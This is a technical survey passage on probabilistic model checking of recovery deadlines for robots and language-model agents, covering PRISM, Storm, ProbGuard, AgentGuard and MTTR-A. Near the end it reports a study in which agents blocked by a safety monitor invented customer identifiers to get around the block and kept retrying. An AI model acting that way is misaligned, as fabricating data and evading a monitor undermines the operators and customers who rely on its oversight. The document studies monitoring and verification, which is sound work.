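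The network's input is a long list of distances, and the team reduced it to five states according to how close the robot is to the nearest obstacle:

- Negligible risk: 3 metres or more.
- Level 1: 2 to 3 metres.
- Level 2: 1 to 2 metres.
- Level 3, the critical situation: less than 1 metre.
- Crash.

They estimated the transition probabilities by counting, as in the Znn.com study. To decide how many runs they needed, they tried up to 500 and found that the results were stable from about 300 onwards, so they used 300 in the later experiments. A small additional chain ends the mission with the same probability at every step, chosen to give missions the right average length.

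Dong and colleagues define several properties on this chain, three of which concern what happens around a critical situation:

- Robustness is the probability that the robot finishes the mission without crashing, given that it gets into a critical situation.
- Detection is based on the expected number of steps before the robot first gets into a critical situation.
- Recovery is the expected number of steps from then until the robot first returns to negligible risk.

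A robot can count as robust without getting away from the obstacle, even though the team describes robustness as recovering from the critical situation. For example, a robot that spends the rest of the mission half a metre from a wall succeeds if it doesn't crash. The name "detection" is also odd, since the model doesn't include a detector. The team reasons that a situation that deteriorates quickly is noticed sooner, so a robot that gets into danger faster has a higher detection score.

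Recovery comes closest to a requirement with a deadline, but Dong and colleagues left it out of their experiments, reporting that PRISM and Storm could not calculate rewards with nested temporal formulas. Their query counts the steps from the start of the mission until the robot has been in a critical situation and then returned to negligible risk. Subtracting the expected time to reach the critical situation should leave the recovery time.

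Neither the nesting nor the subtraction is needed for a deadline. The critical situation is a single state of the chain while the mission is in progress, so what happens next doesn't depend on how the robot got there. The calculation can start in that state:

```
filter(state, P=? [ F<=T "ncrit_situ" ], "crit_situ")
```

Here `crit_situ` means the situation is critical and `ncrit_situ` means the risk is negligible, both with the mission still in progress. PRISM can already answer this query because it is the same kind as the one for the refund agent. Adding support for the nested reward query to a later version of the tools would not help, because the mean recovery time is infinite if the robot can crash before recovering.

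For example, suppose the robot moves one level further from the obstacle with probability 0.6 at each step. From level 3, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays there. From levels 1 and 2, it stays or moves one level closer, with probability 0.2 each. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the end of the mission.

| Deadline (steps) | Probability of returning to negligible risk from level 3 |
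| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| No deadline | 0.81 |

In the full model, a mission that ends before the robot gets clear would count as a failure to recover. A team might prefer to exclude these missions, since the robot did nothing wrong.

If walls count as obstacles, the 3-metre limit prevents the robot from reaching the recovered state in a corridor less than 6 metres wide, because no point there is 3 metres from both walls. A smaller limit would suit such a building better, but changing it means sorting the recorded positions into states again and recounting the transitions.

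Dong and colleagues also tracked the properties during the robot's training and found that they fluctuated heavily at first and then settled. They concluded that standard training does not improve these properties. This training rewards the robot for reaching the goal and keeping away from obstacles, but not for getting out of a critical situation quickly. Developers who want fast recovery will probably have to include it in the training objective.

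### A drone that searches for objects

In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016) wrote the structure of their model by hand and used small simulations only to estimate quantities such as how long a single action takes. Their drone searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. It may drop an object and have to retrieve it, or interrupt the search to recharge. An internal fault can force an emergency landing, which counts as mission failure.

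Each state records the number of objects still to be found, the drone's position, the place where it should resume the search, its operating mode, its battery charge and the time elapsed. The model has 116,191,709 states with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, and 35,649,503 with two objects and a limit of 500 seconds. PRISM built the larger model in about 8 minutes and took 5 to 14 minutes to check each property. The team estimated that simulating the same mission 10,000 times in detail would take more than two weeks.

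The times from the simulations were not whole numbers, but the PRISM model needed whole numbers. The team therefore let each time be rounded either up or down and treated the rounding as a choice in an MDP. This gives a minimum and a maximum for each result:

| Outcome with three objects and 900 seconds | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All objects delivered in time | 0.679 | 0.761 |
| Arena searched but some objects missed | 0.181 | 0.262 |
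| Emergency landing | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The probability of running out of time was negligible. If the drone had to complete the mission with a probability of at least 0.7, these results would not show whether it does, because the rounding leaves a range of 8 percentage points. The 10,000 detailed simulations would determine the simulated drone's success rate to within about 1 percentage point. The 8-point range also doesn't cover errors from simplifying the simulation to the PRISM model. Hoffmann and colleagues planned to prove a formal link between the two but had not yet done so.

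The results are for whole missions, so a mission in which the drone drops an object and picks it up again counts as a success, just like one without problems. To measure how quickly the drone recovers from a drop, an engineer could start the calculation in the states just after the drop. The model would then need a second timer that starts at the drop, because its steps don't all take the same amount of time. This timer would add considerably to the model's 116 million states.

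### Robots that recover and robots that stop

Researchers now often use probabilistic model checking to generate a robot's strategy instead of checking a finished robot, a trend that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe in their survey. Some recent studies check how a given robot handles faults, but many of these robots respond to a fault by stopping.

*Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) directly checks whether an underwater robot recovers in time. It computes the minimum probability that the robot gets from an unsafe state to a safe one within k steps. In both scenarios, this probability was above 0.95 after 5 steps and above 0.99 after 7, so the robot would meet a requirement with T = 5 and p = 0.95. The probability stayed above these levels in the harder mission, even though the two scenarios differed greatly in expected energy use and mission time.

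A robot that helps people get dressed has a different kind of requirement. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the probability that the robot ever aborts the task must be below 0.1:

```
P<0.1 [ F s=8 ]
```

State 8 is the abort state. This formula has no deadline, and a robot that got stuck without finishing or aborting would satisfy it. To rule that out, the team would need a second requirement that the robot complete the task within a certain time.

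The inspection robot mentioned earlier also stops instead of recovering, halting for good when it detects critical radiation. Stopping may well be the safest response for both robots, but someone then has to come and help. To check whether normal service returns by a deadline, the model would have to include that person and how long they take to arrive, as the refund agent's model does with HELP.

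## Can the same tools choose the recovery action or re-check a running system?

Besides passing or failing an agent before deployment, a model checker can find the strategy with the highest probability of recovering by the deadline, and it can repeat the check during operation as new measurements arrive. Both uses depend on the model's accuracy, and during an incident they may use up time the agent needs to recover.

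### Choosing the recovery action

When PRISM answers a `Pmax=?` query, it can also return the strategy that achieves the maximum. For the refund agent, the strategy is to escalate if five or more steps remain and otherwise retry, as found earlier. With this strategy and a deadline of 6 steps, the agent recovers in time with probability 0.969.

This strategy sends every incident to a person if the agent acts as soon as it degrades. Always retrying also meets the 0.9 threshold, with a probability of 0.927, and needs a person in only 2 of 15 incidents. PRISM maximises only the quantity in the query, and this query leaves out staff time. The team could instead look for the strategy that calls a person least often while meeting the requirement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe such multi-objective queries, in which a single strategy has to satisfy several requirements or trade them off.

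*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) used synthesis to improve the search drone described earlier. The original drone followed a fixed route and returned to recharge when its battery fell below a set level. One experiment kept the route but used PRISM to choose when to recharge, to minimise the expected mission time. Across six layouts, this time fell by 39% to 60%. The probability of mission failure fell from 3.8–5.2% to 1.3–3.0%.

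The best strategy was to recharge when the drone was close to its base, before the battery ran low. A recovery requirement does not account for early recharging, because it only covers what happens after the agent enters the undesirable state. A team that synthesises a strategy for recovery alone could therefore miss an easy way to prevent incidents.

Some of the improvement may come from information that a real drone wouldn't have. Each layout had its own model with the objects in fixed positions, so the strategy could time its recharging around them. When the team let PRISM choose the route too, they had to hide the positions, since otherwise the best strategy would be to fly straight to the objects. The new model recorded which cells the drone had explored and gave each unexplored cell the same chance of containing an object. With one object, it had 403,298 states for a 4×4 grid and 64,541,199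 for a 6×4 grid. For two drones that could also wait at the base, PRISM took about four hours on a 5×4 grid.

The team also had to remove the uncertainty about how long each action takes. Hoffmann and colleagues had modelled it as a choice, but an MDP doesn't distinguish between the drone's choices and those of its environment. If PRISM minimises the mission time over both, the result is the time for a mission in which every action is as quick as possible. The refund team would make the same mistake if they modelled a person's response time as a choice and then used `Pmax=?`. A stochastic game avoids the problem by giving the environment's choices to a second player, but the available tools could not handle games as large as the drone models.

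A synthesised strategy is optimal only for the model, so errors in the model can change which action the strategy selects. With 5 steps left, the refund agent's model gives a higher probability of recovery for escalating (0.9375) than for retrying (0.920). If people actually respond with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.5, escalating gives only 0.760, while always retrying gives 0.895. Because the checker selects the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to select actions whose value is overestimated.

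Engineers can look for such problems before deployment. Giaquinta and colleagues note that they can import a synthesised strategy into PRISM for further analysis, or put it back into the detailed simulation from which they built the model. The refund team could do the same with slower response times. This would show how much the results depend on the doubtful response-time estimate, but it wouldn't make the strategy optimal for the real agent.

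### Actions that take time to work

Escalating helps only if a person has enough time to respond. Moreno, Cámara and colleagues (2015) studied a similar problem in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, using an auction website whose traffic varies. The site can run up to three servers, but a new one takes one to four minutes to start. The site can also leave out optional content, such as recommendations, which speeds up responses immediately but reduces revenue.

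Once a minute, a program builds an MDP that covers at least the next five minutes. The forecast of visitor traffic branches three ways in each of the first two periods, with probabilities 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. After that, each branch follows a single forecast. PRISM finds the strategy with the highest expected revenue minus server costs. The site carries out only the current minute's actions, and the program then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

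The team replayed traffic from the 1998 World Cup website and compared this method with one that looked only a minute ahead and ignored the time a server takes to start. The longer look-ahead did better on revenue after costs, number of servers, optional content and late responses. Its advantage grew with the start-up time. Nearly all decisions took less than 3 seconds. However, the team ran each method only once per start-up time and simulated the delay instead of starting real servers.

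To use this method for a recovery requirement, an engineer would replace the financial objective with the probability of recovering by the deadline. The look-ahead would also have to shorten as the deadline approached. If the refund agent always planned six steps ahead, it would escalate even with one step left, when only a retry can still succeed.

### How many disturbances can a strategy absorb?

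A strategy may work well in the model but fail if something occasionally prevents the agent from carrying out its chosen action. Engineers could add such events to the model, but they often don't know how likely they are. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) instead count these events, which they call disturbances. They define a strategy's breaking point as the minimum number of disturbances needed to make it violate its requirement.

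For the refund agent, a disturbance is a step in DEGRADED in which the agent's action has no effect, perhaps because of a network fault. For each number of disturbances, the table gives the lowest probability of recovering within 6 steps, over all the times they could occur.

| Strategy | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always retry | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.875 |
| Always escalate | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
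| Escalate with five or more steps left, otherwise retry | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.875 |

With a threshold of 0.9, always escalating has a breaking point of 2 and always retrying has a breaking point of 3. Always escalating is therefore less resilient, even though it does better without disturbances. The strategy that accounts for the remaining time matches the better of the two in every column.

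These are worst-case breaking points, which limit the number of disturbances in any single run. Grover and colleagues also define an expected breaking point, which averages over runs, and the two can be very different. With a deadline of 4 steps, always retrying has a worst-case breaking point of 1. But an adversary can wait for the few incidents in which the agent is still in DEGRADED with one step left, and waste that step in about two-thirds of them. This brings the probability down to 0.9 with an average of only about one disturbance per hundred incidents.

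Sometimes no finite number of disturbances can break a strategy. With no deadline, an agent that always escalates still recovers with probability 1 after any number of wasted steps. In such cases, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances have to be. To break this strategy, disturbances would have to continue at every step forever in at least one incident in ten.

Grover and colleagues give algorithms for computing the breaking point of a given strategy and for finding the most resilient one. Computing the expected breaking point of a given strategy takes polynomial time. The worst-case algorithms need only polynomial memory but may take much longer. In the worst-case version, the most resilient strategy may also have to depend on how many disturbances have already happened.

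Their requirements are to reach a goal or avoid a danger, with no deadline. To check a deadline, an engineer would have to add a step counter to the model, as the refund example does implicitly. Every disturbance also has the same weight, so a brief network fault and an hour-long outage would both count as one unless the modeller split the outage into steps.

### One formula for many checks

The probabilities in a model can change after deployment, for example when a payment system becomes less reliable. The team can either rerun the model checker after each new estimate or use parametric model checking, which computes the answer once as a formula with the probabilities as variables. The team can then substitute new estimates into the formula without rerunning the model checker.

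Let x be the probability that the refund agent goes from DEGRADED to OK in one step. If the probabilities of moving to HELP and LOST stay the same, the probability of remaining in DEGRADED is s = 0.85 − x. For a deadline of 4 steps, the recovery probability is:

```
D(4) = x (1 + s + s² + s³) + 0.1 (0.875 + 0.75 s + 0.5 s²)
```

For x = 0.60 this gives 0.906, as before. The agent meets the requirement as long as x is at least about 0.573, so the team knows in advance how much deterioration it can tolerate. The formula is (x + 0.1)/(x + 0.15) when there is no deadline, but it gets longer as the deadline increases.

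*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* combines such formulas with Bayesian updates of the probabilities. The robot helps a person put on a garment, which may snag. When it detects a snag that needs action, it can ask the person for help, try to free the garment itself, or abort. After k observations, the estimate of a probability is:

```
c/(c+k) · initial estimate + k/(c+k) · weighted average of observations
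```

The constant c sets the weight of the initial estimate, and newer observations can have more weight than older ones. For the refund agent, suppose the initial estimate of x is 0.60, c is 100, and all observations have equal weight. If the agent then recovers immediately in 22 of 50 visits to DEGRADED, the new estimate is 0.547. The formula gives a recovery probability of 0.893, so the agent no longer meets its requirement. Giving recent observations more weight makes the estimate respond faster to a real change, but also makes it more sensitive to random variation.

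Besides the limit on aborted tasks, the dressing robot must complete the task with probability above 0.9, and within its planned time with probability at least 0.95. The study also limits the expected cost of undetected snags. The study's tools, PRISM and PARAM, could produce formulas only for requirements without a deadline, so it uses simulation for the time limit.

Without a time limit, the completion requirement is too easy to meet. In the published model, the robot returns home after an abort and starts again, so it eventually completes the task with probability 1, as long as each attempt has some chance of success.

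The study concludes that human help and the robot's own attempts can compensate for each other. Its formula for the probability of ever clearing a snag has more than twenty terms in both the numerator and the denominator. With the study's example values, this probability is 0.68 if human help always works and the robot's own attempts never do, and 0.32 in the opposite case. Human help matters more because the robot tries to free the garment itself only 5% of the time.

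Another of the study's formulas gives the probability of an undetected snag:

```
(99 − 98d − 100dm) / (100 − 88d)
```

Here d is the probability of noticing a possible snag, and m is the probability of continuing to monitor it without acting. The formula matches the published model if the robot acts on a possible snag with probability 0.88, so m can be at most 0.12. However, the study also discusses values of m close to 1. For d = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the formula gives about −1.6, which is not a valid probability. PRISM would have rejected a model with these numbers, and a program that evaluates the formula without PRISM needs to make the same check.

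### Plans written by a language model

A strategy synthesised for one map may be useless on another. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a language model writes an ordered list of rules that can apply to many maps. For example, a rule can allow any move that brings a robot closer to its next goal without risking a slip into the path of a moving obstacle. PRISM checks the list on a few small maps. If the list fails, the language model receives details of the failures, including the rules responsible, and writes a new version.

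Before each run, a separate program checks the current list on the new map. If that list fails, the program checks the others in its library, and it has a new one generated only if none passes. If the new list also fails, the program postpones the run or, where possible, has PRISM synthesise a strategy. The program deploys a list only after PRISM has verified every requirement on the new map.

On maps held back for testing, lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed about 90% of the time. The best alternative, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% of the random maps. The checking was essential because the model's first attempts passed, on average, on at most half of their own training maps. The method did worse on Pac-Man, where no list passed for games longer than 20 steps.

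Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. Synthesising a strategy for a single map took 15 to 103 times as long, and generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds. A robot can wait that long before entering a building, but perhaps not when it is already stuck and has a deadline. In that case, a library of lists already shown to pass on the current map would be more useful. The guarantees also assume that the model of each map is exact.

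### Re-checking and switching during a recovery

A check during an incident has to finish well before the deadline. Suppose the refund agent has six steps to recover and waits two of them for PRISM to compute the best strategy. With four steps left, that strategy recovers in time with probability 0.906. If the agent had started retrying immediately, the probability would have been 0.927.

The team can avoid this delay by computing the strategy or formula in advance. The agent can also do something useful while it waits. For example, the auction website can drop optional content while a server starts. AgentGuard and ProbGuard, which monitor language-model agents by re-checking a model while the agents run, have the same time constraint.

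A monitor also needs the right threshold. With a deadline of 4 steps, the refund agent starts with a 0.906 probability of timely recovery. If it is still in DEGRADED or HELP after one step, the probability falls to 0.875. A monitor that compared this with 0.9 would raise an alarm in about a third of incidents, even if the model were perfect. The 0.9 requirement applies to the probability at the start of an incident, which already accounts for incidents that are unresolved after one step.

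Changing strategy partway through recovery can invalidate the original guarantee. With a deadline of 5 steps and a required recovery probability of 0.915, always retrying and escalating immediately both pass. But an agent that retries once and then switches to escalating is following the worst strategy found earlier, which fails with a probability of only 0.9125 of recovering in time.

The agent can compare strategies from its current state, using the time left. After the failed retry, four steps remain, and continuing to retry is more likely to recover in time than escalating (0.906 against 0.875). If the agent switches only when the new strategy is at least as good from that point on, the switch can't reduce the overall probability in the model. However, new estimates can show that the original probability was wrong and that no available strategy now meets the requirement.

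Another solution is to verify a set of allowed actions instead of a single strategy. Some of the rule lists in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* allow several actions in the same state, and PRISM checks the worst combination of them. If that combination passes, the agent can switch among the allowed actions at any time. With a threshold of 0.9 and a deadline of 5 steps, the refund agent could freely mix retrying and escalating. With a deadline of 4 steps, the worst combination fails, so the team would have to restrict the agent's choices.

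## How are these methods applied to agents built on language models?

A language model computes its output from billions of numerical weights. Koohestani (2025) explains in *AgentGuard* why it isn't practical to prove properties of an agent's weights, such as that they never produce a particular action. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method rises steeply as the network grows, and modern language models are far too large for an exhaustive check. Researchers have proved narrower properties, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the output, but these proofs scale badly too. A proof about the weights would also leave out the tools, files and people that help determine whether an agent recovers.

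Researchers therefore check something smaller than the whole agent. If they already have a Markov decision process of the environment, they can ask the language model what it would do in each state. They can also check just the next few words of its output, or estimate a Markov model from the agent's logs.

### Asking the model what it would do in each state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treat the language model as a strategy for a known MDP. Their tool builds the resulting Markov chain as follows:

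1. Turn the initial state into a prompt that describes the situation and asks for an action.
2. Send the prompt to the language model and read an action from its reply. If the reply contains no valid action, use a default.
3. Add the states that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the MDP.
4. Repeat for every new state until there are none left, then pass the chain to Storm.

The tool explores only the states that the language model's choices can lead to, so the chain can be much smaller than the MDP. The language model has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, which the team ensured by fixing the random seed.

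The experiments compared five small open models with controllers trained by reinforcement learning on three simple tasks. The table shows the probability that each one ever reaches the bad outcome.

| Controller | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
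| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The walker has to cross a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Mistral seems to do better than the trained controller, but its chain has only four states, too few to include the goal, which is at least six moves from the start. With these holes, the only way to stay within four squares and never fall in is to try to move up at every step. The walker then stays in the top row forever, either bumping against the edge or slipping sideways.

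Mistral's walker is stuck in a loop but passes because the requirement only forbids falling in. A query such as `P=? [ F<=T "goal" ]` would return 0 for every deadline `T`. The taxi results have a similar weakness, because the prompt doesn't mention passengers and a taxi that never runs out of fuel may not be delivering any.

Nearly all the running time goes into waiting for the language model. DeepSeek-R1 took over four hours to cover the 17 states of the ice task, probably because it reasons at length before answering, while the other models took less than 15 seconds. An agent with thousands of states would therefore be slow to check, even though Storm could analyse a chain of that size almost instantly.

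The prompt describes only the present state, so the language model has no memory of earlier steps. If the refund agent worked this way, it would receive the same prompt every time it was in DEGRADED and give the same answer, so it would either always retry or always escalate. The best strategy is to escalate with five or more steps left and otherwise retry, which the agent could follow only if the prompt included the number of steps left.

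Fixing the seed also hides the randomness that many deployed agents have. Suppose the language model answers "retry" in DEGRADED with probability 0.8 and "escalate" with probability 0.2. If the fixed seed happens to produce "retry", the check gives a probability of 0.906 of recovering within 4 steps, and the agent passes. If the deployed agent draws a new answer each time, the probability is 0.892, and it should have failed. Gross and colleagues point out that knowing the probability of each possible answer might make it possible to check such agents exactly, but the software they used to run the language models didn't provide these probabilities.

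### Checking the text itself

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This process can therefore be modeled as a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far and each transition adds a possible next token. The chain is difficult to check because it has so many states. A vocabulary contains thousands of tokens, so each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by thousands.

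In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them in order of probability until their total probability reaches a limit α or there are k tokens. They put all other tokens into a single terminal state. A separate program scores each text on a measure such as sentiment or similarity to a copyrighted passage, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

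With the opening words of *Lolita* as the prompt, the probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was 0.33 for Gemma 7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma 2B. Given the prompt "The player won because", Mistral 7B used male terms with probability 0.0365 and female terms with probability 0.0030.

These values are lower bounds for the full language model, since some of the discarded texts might also have met the condition. In the gender test α was 0.8, so up to a fifth of the probability could go into the terminal state at each token. After five tokens, the chain might cover only about a third of the probability (0.8^5), or less if the limit of k tokens applied first. The true probability of male terms could therefore be much higher than 0.0365. The team also tested the effect of the cut-off by comparing several settings on Gemma 2B over two tokens. Raising k from 9 to 32,000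 increased the result only from 0.004 to 0.005, but increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

Even with these cuts, modeling five tokens of Mistral's output took about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours of computation. A single tool call can easily be longer than five tokens, so this method can't model a recovery that takes several calls. It might still help with one step. If the refund agent can answer only "retry" or "escalate", its answer is just a few tokens long, and the method could supply the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above.

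The prompt's wording would then be part of what the team had checked. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of male terms changed considerably. A team that rewrites the description of DEGRADED in its prompt should therefore recompute the probabilities.

### Building the model from the agent's log

For most agents, nobody has an existing MDP of the environment. AgentGuard, a tool by Koohestani, estimates one while the agent works. It records each tool call as a transition made up of the state before the call, the action, and the state afterwards. It updates the estimated probabilities as transitions arrive. At intervals, it translates the model into PRISM's language and uses Storm to check a list of properties. The developer can set thresholds that trigger an alert or an automatic response.

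AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani shows how it would work with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The developer defines the states by hand, which here are the stages of the repair: understanding the bug, collecting information, trying to fix it, and success or failure. Koohestani gives no figures for how well AgentGuard's predictions match what RepairAgent then does. He suggests future work on constructing the states automatically and on making re-checking faster, since repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for a complex agent.

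The proposed queries include the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes, and the maximum probability that it never writes a fix. None of them has a deadline. Because the model is an MDP, they give results for the best or worst choices the agent could make, rather than the choices it usually makes. For a refund agent that retries and escalates equally often, `Pmax=?` would give 0.906 for a deadline of 4 steps instead of the 0.880 found earlier.

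A monitor meant to predict this agent's behaviour should weight each action by how often the agent chooses it, which the log records. This weighting turns the MDP into a Markov chain. In Koohestani's example, after a new hypothesis RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and searches for similar API calls 25% of the time.

The maximum probability of success is still useful as an upper limit. If even the best choices give a low probability of success, the operator may as well stop the agent or take over. The maximum probability of never writing a fix is less informative because it is 1 whenever the model allows the agent to collect information forever, even if the real agent always tries a fix after a few searches.

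### Intervening before something goes wrong

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally named Pro2Guard, builds its states from yes-or-no features. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The three features are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These give at most eight states, and a domain expert removes impossible combinations.

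ProbGuard estimates a Markov chain by counting transitions in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible, so that those missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero. The result of a recovery check depends heavily on the expert's list of possible transitions. If the list included a move from LOST to OK, the refund agent would have a way out of LOST that nobody had observed, and its probability of recovery with no deadline would rise from 0.933 to 1.

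While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning gives the safety rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

#### Household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each Markov chain from 30 runs, far fewer than their own error bounds require.

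| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if it is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

When ProbGuard stops the agent at the strictest threshold, it prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent completes only about one task in ten. Warning the agent prevents more unsafe behaviour and lets it complete more tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on safety checks for such agents, gives the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%. That figure is relative to the agent without ProbGuard; with warnings, the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

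Without ProbGuard, the two rates add up to 100%, so apparently every run was either unsafe or successful. With warnings, they add up to 62%. In the other 38% of runs, the agent avoided the danger but didn't finish the task. These runs would matter most to someone studying recovery, but the two rates don't show whether the agent was stuck or would have finished with more time.

#### Traffic rules with a time limit

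ProbGuard's driving tests come closer to checking a recovery requirement. They use Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and has no language model. One traffic rule requires the car to start moving within 10 seconds of the light turning green if nothing is in the way. This has the same form as requiring an agent to return to OK within T steps of entering DEGRADED.

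To check such a rule, Wang and colleagues combine the Markov chain with a countdown that starts when the triggering condition occurs. If the required response comes in time, the countdown resets. Otherwise, it moves to a permanent violation state. PRISM computes the probability of never reaching that state.

The countdown, as defined in the paper, allows one step too many. It starts at K, falls by one after each step without a response, and reports a violation only if there is still no response on the step after it reaches zero. For the car, the extra step is a tenth of a second. But for the refund agent with a deadline of 3 steps, it would raise the computed probability from 0.875 to 0.906, so the agent would pass a threshold of 0.9 that it should fail. Starting the countdown at K−1 fixes this.

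An agent that keeps having new incidents would also need a different query. As we saw earlier, the refund agent is certain to miss a deadline eventually, so its probability of never reaching the violation state is 0, and a monitor based on this probability would intervene constantly. A short simulated drive avoids this problem because it soon ends. For the refund agent, the probability of recovering from the current incident in the time left would be more useful.

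At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard gave no false alarms on the safe drives and warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance, three of them by less than a second. Raising the threshold to 0.5 brought the false-alarm rate to 75%. At 0.7, the longest warning increased to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100%, so an operator would learn nothing from an alarm.

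For the household agent, PRISM took 430 milliseconds on average to compute a probability. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by computing the values for all states in advance, which cuts the total to less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states. The same approach would work for a recovery deadline, but it would need a stored value for each combination of state and steps left. The backward calculation produces all of these values in one pass.

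### Where recovery comes in

Apart from the traffic rules, these methods compute the probability of reaching a bad or final state. An agent's ability to recover affects that probability, but the result doesn't show how long recovery takes.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, that specify, verify or enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They write that probabilistic model checking of agent plans is limited to ProbGuard among these studies and AgentGuard outside them, but this leaves out other work. Gross and colleagues used Storm to check a language model's choice of actions, and *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* uses PRISM to analyse rule lists generated by a language model. Koohestani also describes VeriPlan, one of the 38 studies, as using PRISM. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a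 repeated search found 11 relevant papers missing from their review. They still seem right that most of the studies they reviewed don't use probabilities, even though the agents behave randomly. For future research, they suggest PCTL checks on Markov chains learned from traces.

The survey also describes a study in which safety checks seem to have created a recovery problem. The agents handled transactions for customers, and a monitor blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, they often made up a customer identifier to get around the block. The monitor blocked that too, and the agents kept trying. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very weak because it comes from a single study with two language models.

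If other agents behave like this, a monitor that blocks actions also needs a recovery requirement. For example, an agent might need to have at least a 0.9 probability of returning to useful work within 4 tool calls of a blocked action. A system that blocks every unsafe action but leaves the agent in a loop would fail this requirement.

### Measuring how long recovery takes

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery to groups of language-model agents. It measures recovery from failures of reasoning or coordination, in which the software keeps running but the agents have lost track of the task. Possible responses include making a new plan, returning to a saved state, repeating a tool call and asking a person for approval. The paper tests the measure in 200 runs of a simulated system built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The agents retrieved news articles, and the simulation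 caused their reasoning to drift.

The definition is ambiguous about when recovery time starts. Or's formula measures from the moment the system detects a fault, but the paper also divides recovery time into detection, decision and execution. As with the refund agent's deadline, a team using the measure has to choose one starting point.

The formula covers only faults that end in recovery, so it has the same weakness as averaging the refund agent's recovery time over the incidents that ended. A few long waits for human approval can distort the mean, so Or also suggests the median, but the median is even less informative about a deadline. The refund agent's median is one step, because 60% of incidents end that quickly, yet more than 9% miss the 4-step deadline.

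When there are several agents, Or's method averages each agent's recovery times and then averages those averages. Suppose one agent recovers from 1,000 faults in 2 seconds each, and another recovers from a single fault in 60 seconds. The group average is 31 seconds, although 1,000 of the 1,001 recoveries took 2 seconds.

Or also defines a reliability score:

```
NRR = 1 − (mean time to recovery) / (mean time between faults)
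```

The paper proves that this score is a lower bound on the long-run share of time in which the system works properly, assuming that working periods and recoveries alternate forever. The refund agent violates this assumption because it eventually enters LOST and stays there. Its long-run share of working time is therefore 0, but its score is 0.968, because it works for 50 steps on average between faults and takes about 1.6 steps to recover when it does recover.

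Individual recovery times are more useful for a deadline than any of these averages. A team can divide the number of incidents in which the agent recovered within T steps by the total number of incidents, including those in which it never recovered. A Markov chain built from the same log also shows how long the agent spends in each state, and the team can change one of its probabilities to estimate the effect of an improvement.

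### From a repair agent's log to a recovery check

The example below shows how a team could build such a chain for an agent similar to RepairAgent. The log is invented, but the tools are RepairAgent's.

| Call | Tool | Result | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `express_hypothesis` | Suspects the date format | WORKING |
| 2 | `search_code_base` | Finds the date parser | WORKING |
| 3 | `write_fix` | Two tests fail | WORKING |
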